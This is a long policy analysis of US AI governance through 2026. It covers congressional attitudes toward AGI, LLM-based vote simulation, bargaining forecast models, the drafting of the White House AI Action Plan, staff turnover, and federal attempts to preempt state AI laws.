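Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the author left them out of the plots. Roughly 20 members took AGI seriously. The post names 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. These counts match the post's first finding, that attention to AGI is rare but not partisan.

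Worry about AI as a threat to humanity is more partisan, at least among those most worried, a majority of whom are Democrats. Among the members it names, the post lists nine of the ten Democrats as having at least some concern about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans, one of whom is only a "maybe". Both parties talk about AI largely in terms of China, but the most conservative members are more likely than the most progressive to discuss it only in those terms.

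Three of the members most concerned about safety have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. This may mean, as the post suggests, that people who understand the technology fear it, but three people are a small sample.

The author reports that checks of many of the quotes turned up at least one minor error, and that the scores looked reasonable in spot checks but varied. To reduce this variation, the author averaged over the scores GPT-4o might have given, weighted by their probabilities. No second model checked the research. Carvão, Adler and colleagues, who built a tool for scoring AI policies, likewise warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) that results from commercial language models vary with the prompt and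 the model. The post's plots suggest that moderates worry less than members at either extreme, but a commenter pointed out that this could be an illusion because Congress has few moderates.

A more serious objection, from a commenter who works in policy, is that a politician can say she is concerned about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, using some flaw in each as an excuse. The scores therefore measure what members are willing to say in public rather than how they will vote. They still have some value, since a member who has warned about AGI on the record would find it a little more awkward to oppose a testing bill. But they can't supply the ideal points that the pivotal politics model needs.

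The 151 silent members are also a problem. The *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, gave a red mark to candidates whose websites did not mention AI. Silence is reasonable evidence that AI is a low priority for a member, but it is not evidence of opposition. Members who have never taken a position may be the easiest to bargain with, and leaving them out of the data omits many of the votes a sponsor would need.

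A later survey found a much sharper party divide. In June 2026 Anusha Mathur of the news site NOTUS used the statements and sponsored bills of 256 members to classify each as generally critical of AI, generally positive or in between. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In each party, less than 15% held the opposite view.

The two surveys don't contradict each other, since a member can like the AI industry and still expect AGI. Mathur's question is more relevant to legislation, but her categories are broad. One Republican senator probably counted as positive for wanting faster permits for AI infrastructure, which is compatible with wanting safety tests for models.

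Mathur also emailed every member to ask whether she had got their position right, which the $300 survey had not done. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Anxious press staff for Democrats told her that "critical" was too simple, and the number of Democrats in that category fell by a dozen. Representative Dave Min had warned at a roundtable that AI might lead to a revolution. After her email, he sent a statement that praised AI's "exciting" innovations but also noted its dangers, and she moved him to "mixed". It is hard to say which statement better predicts his votes. Still, the discomfort in these replies suggests that many Democrats who criticise AI don't want to be known as its opponents.

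### Simulated legislators

Language models can also predict votes directly. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) had a model play 432 members of the House. For each member, the model received a biography, facts about the district, a list of sponsored bills and 20 past votes. It considered each bill in light of the member's own judgement, the voters' wishes and the party line. It predicted the leaders' votes first, then used those predictions to help predict everyone else's.

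Using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, this method predicted 91.8% of votes correctly when rival methods had a fifth of the data to learn from, compared with 80.9% for a variant of the ideal-point model. With three-fifths of the data, the figures were 92.1% and 86.1%, and the best rival reached 91.7%. The language model's advantage was therefore larger when past votes were scarce, as they are on AI.

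Li and colleagues also removed one kind of information at a time. Accuracy fell to 83.4% without past votes and to 83.6% without sponsorship, so a member's sponsorship record was nearly as useful as her voting record. Removing the facts about her district barely changed accuracy.

A model could do well on such a test if its training data included the results. To check, Li and colleagues swapped the names of members with opposing views, and accuracy fell only to 90.1%. This suggests the model relied mainly on the profiles, although it might still have recognised some of the bills. Many House votes are also easy to predict. Li and colleagues illustrate the model's reasoning with a Republican's vote for a coin commemorating the Marine Corps.

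Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, used Meta's Llama 3 to simulate 710 members' decisions in 47 important votes in 2024. They chose this model because its training data ended before the first vote, which reduced the risk that it had memorised the results. The best version had a weighted F1 score of 0.793 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.666 for always predicting the most common vote. It almost never predicted an abstention, and it did worst on parties at the edges of the political spectrum.

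Members of the same political group in the European Parliament vote together about 95% of the time, according to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). The language models it tested did worse at predicting votes than a simple rule that assumes every member votes with their group's majority. An analyst can't be certain of the majority position before the vote, but finding out what party leaders intend is probably a better use of time than simulating hundreds of individual members.

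Analysts of close votes most need to predict the exceptions, and models seem to do this poorly. When *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) compared a model's estimates with Swiss MPs' voting records, the model was least accurate on differences among the Social Democrats. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that results in earlier simulations changed with the wording of the prompt and from run to run. These tests used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so current systems may well do better.

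All these tests start from votes that took place, and a better model would not fix that. If a committee chair never schedules an AI bill, there is no vote to predict. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) does simulate the committee stage. Nine members say how large a version of a bill they want, and the chair can then kill it, shrink it, expand it or pass it on unchanged. Agencies bargain over its budget, and interest groups offer contributions. But the 100 bills are fictional, and Onami and colleagues decided in advance that members with districts would weigh their constituents' interests at 0.7 and their party's position at 0.3. The simulation is a way to experiment with institutions, but it provides little evidence of what any real chair will do.

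### From positions to a forecast

After estimating what officials want, an analyst can try to predict what they will agree on. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed a well-known method for this. *Political Scenario Prediction Using Game theory* (2024) lists the inputs for each actor: a position on the issue, salience, and potential influence (often called capability). The position is what the actor currently asks for in negotiations, which may differ from what the actor most wants.

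The simplest forecast is an average of the positions, weighted by capability and salience:

forecast = Σ(capability × salience × position) / Σ(capability × salience)

Suppose three officials are negotiating over an AI testing rule, on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 100 (the strictest):

| Official | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| B | 50 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
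| C | 80 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The forecast is (0.30 × 20 + 0.54 × 50 + 0.36 × 80) / 1.20 = 51.5. Official A is the most powerful but pays little attention to the rule, so A's position has the least weight. If an incident or a lobbying campaign raises A's salience to 0.9, A's weight triples and the forecast falls to 41, even though no official's position on the rule has changed.

Estimating salience therefore deserves as much effort as estimating position. In the original example, misjudging A's position by 20 points would change the forecast by only five points, while confusing a salience of 0.3 with one of 0.9 for A would change it by more than ten. Salience is also harder to observe and can change within a week.

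Bueno de Mesquita's own model is more complicated than this average. For every pair of actors, it calculates what each expects to gain by challenging the other, and what each thinks the other expects. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bruce Bueno de Mesquita*, actors then shift their positions over several rounds of bargaining, and the forecast is the position of the weighted median actor, with half the total weight on either side. Unlike a mean, a median can change abruptly as weights shift. In the example, it stays at 50 until A's salience reaches 0.9, where A has exactly half the total weight, and drops straight to 20 above that.

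Outsiders have trouble checking the full model because Bueno de Mesquita never explained all the details of the simulation in one place, according to the blog Entropic Thoughts.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The best-known independent comparison is *The European Union Decides* (2006), by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König. They and their colleagues tested many models against the outcomes of 66 legislative proposals, using data that included the positions of the governments and EU institutions involved. Achen found that the weighted average was among the most accurate. Models built around the formal voting rules generally did worse, and Bueno de Mesquita's expected-utility model (called the "challenge model" in this literature) did no better than the weighted average.

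This counts against the pivotal politics approach. A likely explanation is that EU governments deal with one another constantly and dislike ending a negotiation without agreement, so they look for something everyone can accept. American politicians, by contrast, often prefer no AI law to a bad one. The weighted average should therefore work better for the must-pass defence bill than for a stand-alone AI bill that a hostile president would readily veto.

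Predictions about EU decisions may have depended more on how researchers measured preferences than on which procedural model they chose. Junge and König (2007) describe earlier work in which predictions differed depending on whether researchers placed the actors on one dimension or two, while rival models of the EU's procedures produced nearly the same predictions.

This evidence is less reassuring for anyone forecasting an individual official's behaviour. Bargaining models describe how actors change their positions, but Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004) pointed out in *Bargaining in the European Union* that earlier researchers had tested them only on final outcomes. A model can predict the outcome correctly while being wrong about every actor, if the errors cancel.

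The data also came partly from interviews with insiders, sometimes held after the decision. Arregui cites an interview that Thomson conducted on 26 July 2000 about a cocoa and chocolate directive dated 23 June. Someone who already knows who won may well remember the winners as stronger or keener than they seemed beforehand.

Bueno de Mesquita has since built a new model. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* he reported that it beat its competitors in most tests on EU data, even though one critical variable took the same value in all but nine cases. It did best where politics was most competitive and coercive, as its theory implies. That is encouraging for using it on conflicts such as the one over state AI laws, but the evidence would be stronger if someone other than the model's inventor had run the tests.

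The alternative to a model is usually an expert's opinion, and experts have a poor record at forecasting. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about two decades of forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did worse than simple statistical rules, such as extrapolating from recent trends. Those who drew on many different ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory, and famous experts were no more accurate than others.

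In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) agreed with Tetlock that forecasting tools should be tested against both experts and rival models, and argued that some models had beaten both. His approach still depends on experts to supply the positions and saliences, but they only have to report what each official wants now, which they may know quite well. The model then calculates the prediction.

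A forecaster can also have a good record while knowing very little. Someone who predicted the failure of every stand-alone federal bill requiring safety tests for AI models would have been right every time so far, even if they could not name anyone who stopped one.

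## White House advisers and the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. It makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, on subjects ranging from data centre permits to military drones. Dean Ball, an adviser at the White House science and technology office (OSTP), did most of the drafting and left the government soon afterwards. He then explained how he had drafted it in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview with Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works.

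Ball would score zero on a voting-power index, because any influence he had over the plan was informal. His account shows how such influence works, though he had reason to exaggerate his own.

### Getting into the room

OSTP controls neither funding nor any step of the policy process that other officials must go through. It was also small. Ball counted 25 or 30 staff when he left, and former staff had told him there were about 150 under Joe Biden.

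Rank mattered only at the very top, among the few officials with the title of assistant to the president, such as Ball's boss, OSTP director Michael Kratsios. Below that level, people invited whoever could tell them something useful immediately, so Ball did not need the promotion he had assumed he would need before anyone listened to him. He estimated that the chief of staff planned about ten days ahead, which meant that advice that took a month to prepare came too late. Many of his colleagues also had no settled way of thinking about AI, so he probably faced far less competition than an adviser on tax would have.

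### The interagency process

White House staff rarely carry out their own ideas. They depend on the departments to do so, and consult them through the interagency process.

Suppose an adviser has drafted an executive order on AI. She first works out which agencies have a stake in it (known as "equities") and sends them the text. Some of their comments correct mistakes, such as assigning Commerce work that the State Department already does. Others ask for changes that another agency opposes, and she has to choose between them. She revises the text and asks each agency for its clearance, meaning its consent. Lawyers then check the order before it goes to the president.

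The adviser who "holds the pen" chooses between conflicting comments on a draft. Ball held the pen for most of the Action Plan's drafting, and he considers this the main source of his influence. Statecraft's interviewer notes that Tom Kalil, second in command at OSTP under Barack Obama, taught his staff a similar rule, "own the paper". This is some confirmation from an administration of the other party, although Kalil worked in the same weak office and may have valued the pen for the same reason.

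In Tsebelis's terms, whoever drafts a document is an agenda setter, choosing among the texts that every agency would clear. If many agencies have to clear the whole document, there may be few such texts. Ball's most important decision may therefore have been to change who cleared which parts.

Ball divided the plan up and sent each agency only the groups of recommendations in which it appeared, with the paragraph introducing each group. An agency named in one recommendation out of a group of five got all five, and Commerce appeared so often that it saw nearly everything. This created roughly 20 to 40 small consultations running in parallel. The other White House offices got the full text about a month before publication. The agencies got it only at the last minute, and Ball asked them to clear only their own parts. He also used AI to simulate the agencies' objections and prepare answers.

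Ball's stated reasons for splitting the plan were to prevent leaks and to avoid comments from career officials on matters outside their field. Splitting it also made it much easier to pass. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each agency has a 5% chance of blocking any given recommendation. If 20 agencies must all clear a recommendation, its chance of surviving is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If only two must clear it, the chance is about 90%. An agency also couldn't easily hold up one section to win a concession in another, because it hadn't seen the other section.

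This freedom depended on the plan not being binding. It uses "should" and never "shall", so an agency that disliked a recommendation could clear it and later ignore it. The accompanying executive orders did bind agencies, and Ball's office ran ordinary interagency processes for them. He says these processes were quick, but he doesn't claim to have had the same freedom in designing them.

### The reorganisation of May 2025

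OSTP traditionally deferred to the National Security Council (NSC), which had more staff and authority and often led on technology. In late May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also running the NSC, reorganised it. Many of the technology matters the two offices had shared passed to OSTP by default, and anything connected with AI went to Ball. He might, for example, inherit a half-finished executive order and have to find out what the agencies thought of it and whether it was still a good idea.

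Ball's influence grew between May and June because of his post, since he knew no more about AI than before. Without the NSC, OSTP had more say inside the White House but perhaps less outside it. Even a cabinet secretary finds it hard to resist the senior White House advisers when they all agree, and the NSC had been the most influential member of that coalition.

The reorganisation explains little about the Action Plan. OSTP had been given the lead in January, and Ball estimates that by late April the text was already about 75% similar to the final version. The agencies and the rest of the White House therefore changed at most about a quarter of it, which supports his claim that the first draft matters a great deal.

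### Checking Ball's account

The public record broadly supports Ball's account but shows that more people were involved than he describes. Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025 gave his science adviser, his AI and crypto adviser and his national security adviser 180 days to produce the plan. (Ball conflates this order with the revocation of Biden's AI order three days earlier.) Kratsios, David Sacks and Rubio, who held those posts by July, put their names to the published plan. Any of them could have overruled Ball. OSTP also had a senior policy adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, a former technology investor.

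The clearest signs of Ball's personal influence on the plan are small. He wanted a section on farming but left it out because he had too few proposals he was sure of. He also gave less prominence than Biden had to building data centres on federal land, because he doubted that land was the real constraint and distrusted the government as a landlord. The plan may have made this second change without him, since parts of Trump's coalition opposed using federal land.

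If the White House's screening of applicants works, Ball's likely replacement would have shared most of his views and pushed policy in much the same direction. The personnel office asked applicants to predict the president's position on issues he had never discussed, and to defend the prediction. Ball therefore probably made the most difference to how specific the plan was. He says most government AI strategies only list benefits and risks, whereas his named two to six actions for each objective, all possible under existing laws and budgets. He had done most of the research before joining the White House, which he thinks is a bad place to develop new ideas. A replacement without ready proposals might well have produced a vaguer document.

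The plan's effect on what agencies did is harder to judge. Ball reports that in his last weeks they began asking for OSTP's opinion and citing the plan to justify their own projects. Companies also cited it, which he attributes to flattery, and some of the agencies may have had the same motive. He doubted that he was the right person to make the intelligence agencies track Chinese AI companies, one of the plan's harder recommendations. That would take deadlines and officials with long-standing relationships at those agencies. The interviewer also cites reports of a bottleneck at Commerce, where Secretary Howard Lutnick was personally approving every contract above $100,000.

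Ball says that when an agency refuses to act, the remedy is to call the chief of staff. An adviser who drafts a document can settle disputes over its wording, but needs someone with the president's authority to settle a dispute over whether to act at all.

### Three departures

By November 2026 Sacks, Krishnan and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had all left their posts. Comparing policy under an official with policy under their successor is a rough test of whether the person or the post mattered. The test is most informative if the official left for a reason unrelated to policy and little else changed at the time.

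Sacks comes closest to meeting the first condition. He is a Silicon Valley investor who served as Trump's "AI czar", the usual Washington name for a White House official who coordinates one issue across departments. He was a special government employee, a status that permits only 130 days of work a year, and he stepped down in 2026 when he reached that limit. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports, so he still had a formal way to advise the president.

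The administration continued to oppose binding safety rules after Sacks left. Trump had issued the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws while Sacks was czar, and there was still no federal requirement to test models after his departure. Safeguards did receive more attention, however. By mid-September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The leading companies signed their voluntary commitments at the end of that month.

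Sacks's later statements make one explanation less likely, which is that he had been holding safeguards back. NPR reports that he backed the idea of a slowdown and the warnings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that he told technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He may have said this because he was worried about AI or because he was tired of hearing companies ask for regulation. Either way, the remark leaves safety to the companies' choice, much as the September commitments did, so he could probably have supported those commitments if he had still been czar.

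A better explanation is that the models had become more capable and the people building them were publicly warning that AI could go rogue, which any AI czar would have heard.

Krishnan left at the end of June. His departure is the least informative of the three, because Wiles was already coordinating AI policy and the discussions about guardrails continued through the summer. No particular decision can be traced to his absence.

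As chief of staff, Wiles oversees the president's staff and has a large say in who sees him. AI is not normally part of that job, but for about eight months Wiles was the "undisputed AI wrangler", in the words of The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, and directed the many departments and agencies involved. OSTP kept the same legal powers but lost the central position it had held when Ball was writing the plan.

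Wiles's authority over the process didn't bring Trump's advisers to agree on policy. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that they were openly split by the start of September. They were still split a month later. The reporting doesn't show whether Wiles kept the split from getting worse or was the person to whom each faction took its complaints.

### The search for a czar

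On 19 September 2026, Trump said he would create an "AI Force" and appoint a new czar. Two days later, the White House still hadn't explained whether the Force was a branch of the military or just a title, according to *The White House will not say what Trump's AI Force is* (Stanciuc, 2026). It seems nobody had designed the post before Trump announced it.

Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, argued that Trump wanted to counter several weeks of bad publicity for the industry and that a new adviser would make little difference. The administration usually maintained that the leading AI companies could police themselves, and an adviser whom Trump could dismiss at will was unlikely to overturn that position.

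Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, soon emerged as a frontrunner, according to three people familiar with the search cited in *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026). He already had a central role in AI policy, including that week's talks with China. Three days later, *Trump Nixes Bessent As AI Czar, Now the Hunt Continues* (Clark, 2026) reported that Trump had turned him down. That report deserves some caution because it appeared on RedState, a conservative opinion site, but Trump did choose someone else nine days afterwards. Gold and Talcott's anonymous sources may have been promoting Bessent, so he may never have been as close to the job as he appeared.

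The choice was Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor in New York. He also took charge of the Force, by then called the Super Intelligence Force after Trump's preferred term for AI. NPR lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's under secretary for research among the Force's members. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

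Bessent therefore did not get the title, but he kept his place in the discussions and all the powers of the Treasury. Not having the title may have made little difference to his influence. Trump described the Force's job as coordinating the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, which gives it no legal authority of its own. Its members can act only through the powers they already had. For example, the trade commission's chairman can bring a case against a company with or without a seat on the Force.

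Clayton's appointment didn't obviously change policy. He had already called AI a national security issue and rejected a pause in its development, arguing that other countries would carry on. According to *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (Political Wire, 2026), the Force's first assignment was to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The Force would also have to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". More than 14 months after the Action Plan, the White House was still deciding what its own role should be.

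### After Wiles

On 6 November, days after the Republicans lost Congress, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace Wiles as chief of staff from 9 November. Wiles moved to Trump's political operation (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). The timing suggests that the election, not AI, prompted the change.

The Information describes a "void" that the White House was moving to fill, which is good evidence that the role of coordinating AI policy belonged to Wiles personally and rested on the president's trust in her. If it had belonged to the chief of staff's post, Miller would have inherited it that day. Clayton now holds the formal title of AI czar, but it is less clear that he can make cabinet secretaries cooperate as Wiles could, and no one else has publicly taken over that part of her work.

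The chief of staff can also influence who holds other posts. Within two weeks of Miller's taking over, Sean Cairncross was out as national cyber director, the White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reported that Miller had pushed for this, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials. Cairncross had no formal experience in cybersecurity when Trump nominated him in early 2025, yet he kept the job throughout Wiles's time as chief of staff. This suggests that he lost his post because the chief of staff changed, but Wiles might have dropped him too, since a run of technology outages in mid-November had also embarrassed the administration.

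Clayton benefited most. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that he is now also acting cyber director, until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), a former official said this could concentrate more authority in the White House, while a senior administration official stressed that the arrangement was temporary. Clayton was given these jobs because Trump increasingly relies on him. At his level, the president's confidence seems to count for more than the kind of expertise that got Ball into meetings.

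Ball's account of how the White House treats the departments is also out of date. In 2025 he described an administration that generally let Commerce write its own rules. By November 2026 a White House office had asked the Commerce staff who test AI models to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That story appeared the day before Miller took over, so he can't have made the request as chief of staff.

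Trump preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules throughout these changes. His advisers had more influence over the wording of documents, the choice of officials and how much attention AI received. This supports 80,000 Hours in ranking the White House first, but the ranking treats the Executive Office of the President as one institution. In little more than a year, the lead on AI passed from OSTP to the chief of staff and then to an intelligence director whose agency is outside the Executive Office.

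Frequent turnover also favours the status quo. One official told Sabin that the gaps in cyber leadership would in some ways return control of the public narrative to the companies. The same could easily happen with AI safety, where companies already handle whatever the government doesn't require anyone else to do.

The Super Intelligence Force's report is due around the end of January 2027. If Ball is right about the influence of drafters, its content will depend heavily on whoever writes the first draft, and that person is probably not on the published list of members.

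## The fight over state AI laws

While Trump's advisers argued over voluntary safeguards, the states kept passing binding AI laws. Between May 2025 and June 2026, members of Congress and the administration made five main attempts to stop or override these laws, none of which has produced a federal statute.

### The moratorium in the budget bill

The budget bill that the House passed in May 2025 included a ten-year ban, or moratorium, on state AI laws. Its main champion in the Senate was Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee. Budget bills can contain only spending and tax measures, and Cruz met this requirement by making the ban a condition on federal broadband grants. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators objected to putting popular internet grants at risk, while others thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping. The opponents included 40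 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the unhappy Republicans. Her state has a large music industry and a 2024 law against using AI to imitate artists' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, including some on child safety. Cruz said Trump had told him it was "a terrific agreement".

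The deal collapsed within hours of first being reported. On the evening of Monday 30 June, Blackburn joined the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in proposing an amendment to delete the whole provision, as Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports. Blackburn said the compromise's language had problems. She also argued that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to protect children.

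Cruz withdrew the compromise. According to Sentinel Colorado, he said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, and he blamed opponents including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader. Shortly after 4 a.m. the next day, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, with Cruz voting against his own provision. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep it.

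### From the defence bill to an executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption, this time through the must-pass defence bill, which isn't subject to the limits on budget bills. Members of both parties disliked the idea, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded in early December that it would not be in the bill. There was no recorded vote, so the public record doesn't show which negotiators refused.

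The White House had not waited for the result. Broadband Breakfast (2025), a trade news site, reported that a draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked on 19 November. Trump signed the final version on 11 December, with Cruz beside him.

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) uses three main instruments. The first is litigation. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, for example on the grounds that they regulate commerce between states or conflict with existing federal rules.

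The second is money. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion broadband programme. These are the funds left over after a state has paid for building networks. Other agencies were to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants. A state that had already passed such a law might have to promise not to enforce it while it received the money.

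Third, Sacks and Kratsios, Trump's advisers on AI and science, were to draft a law for Congress to pass that would preempt state rules. The draft was not to override state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so they don't stop the task force from challenging a child safety law in court.

The order cannot cancel a state law. State law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and agency rules authorised by Congress, and Congress has given the president no general power over state AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticised major news outlets for reporting that the order could block state laws.

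The president also can't freely add conditions to money that Congress has already assigned. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the administration's implicit theory is that the broadband statute lets officials consider a state's AI policy when they judge whether its plans for the money serve the public interest. That theory seems strained, since a law on AI hiring software has little to do with how a state spends broadband funds. The order requires the funding restriction only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

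### What the litigation task force has done

The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its members come from the Solicitor General's office, the Civil Division and the Justice Department's leadership offices. The department's two best-known interventions since then have been in lawsuits brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

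The first suit was against Colorado, whose law on "algorithmic discrimination" was the only one Trump's order criticised by name. The law required companies to assess and disclose the risk of bias in AI used for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department didn't respond when asked whether the case was part of the work the order required.

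Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed the same day to ask the court for a pause, and said he did not intend to enforce the law until new rules were in place. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

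The task force may deserve only part of the credit for this outcome, because the legislature had already postponed the original law once and Polis had expressed doubts about it when he signed it in 2024. In their joint request for a pause, quoted by StateScoop, the parties gave the possibility of new legislation as the reason. The lawsuit probably helped those who wanted a weaker law, but Colorado was unlikely to keep the original law even without the lawsuit.

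The second suit concerned Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. The ban had passed by a nearly unanimous vote. xAI sued in late July, days before the ban took effect. In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company and citing Trump's order, although the White House had earlier said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. The department argued that the state's definition of an intimate body part was too broad and would cover a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

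On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, calls this a defeat for the Justice Department as well as xAI. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, so the narrow ruling leaves the larger question of federal power open. xAI has appealed.

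The rest of the order has moved slowly. The Federal Trade Commission was supposed to explain by March when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs", but it didn't put a proposed statement out for comment until 1 July. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that the proposal used Colorado's law as its example, although Colorado had already repealed it. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law at all.

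Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee in April that he hoped to finish the guidance on leftover broadband money within two months. A letter from the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026) shows that states were still waiting for it on 11 June.

The threat to withhold money can deter state lawmakers even if Lutnick never carries it out. Some Missouri lawmakers hesitated over an AI bill because they feared losing $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Without guidance, they could not know which bills would put the money at risk. But Missouri seems not to have been typical. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. In Illinois, a bill requiring independent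 audits of large AI developers passed with almost no opposition.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft for a House bill. Two more members of each party joined them. The draft offered federal duties in exchange for blocking state laws, whereas Cruz's moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting any safety rules in their place.

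The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists some of the laws affected, including a California requirement to publish summaries of training data. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the text does not distinguish between federalising a state law and preempting it.

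In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would have to cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

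House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control over AI, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it.

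### The White House offers a trade

Days later, news emerged that the White House was negotiating a different bargain with senators. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and in return pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (which protects people against unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness) and age verification rules. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Blackburn was leading the work on the text.

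Her role is consistent with what she said in 2025, when she argued that Congress should pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it stopped states from acting. The White House was now offering her the Kids Online Safety Act, along with protections for artists. The offer might also have attracted Democrats, since the Senate had passed a version of the children's safety bill by 91–3 in 2024. But it did not address the concerns of people worried mainly about catastrophic risk, and free speech groups objected to the online safety bills.

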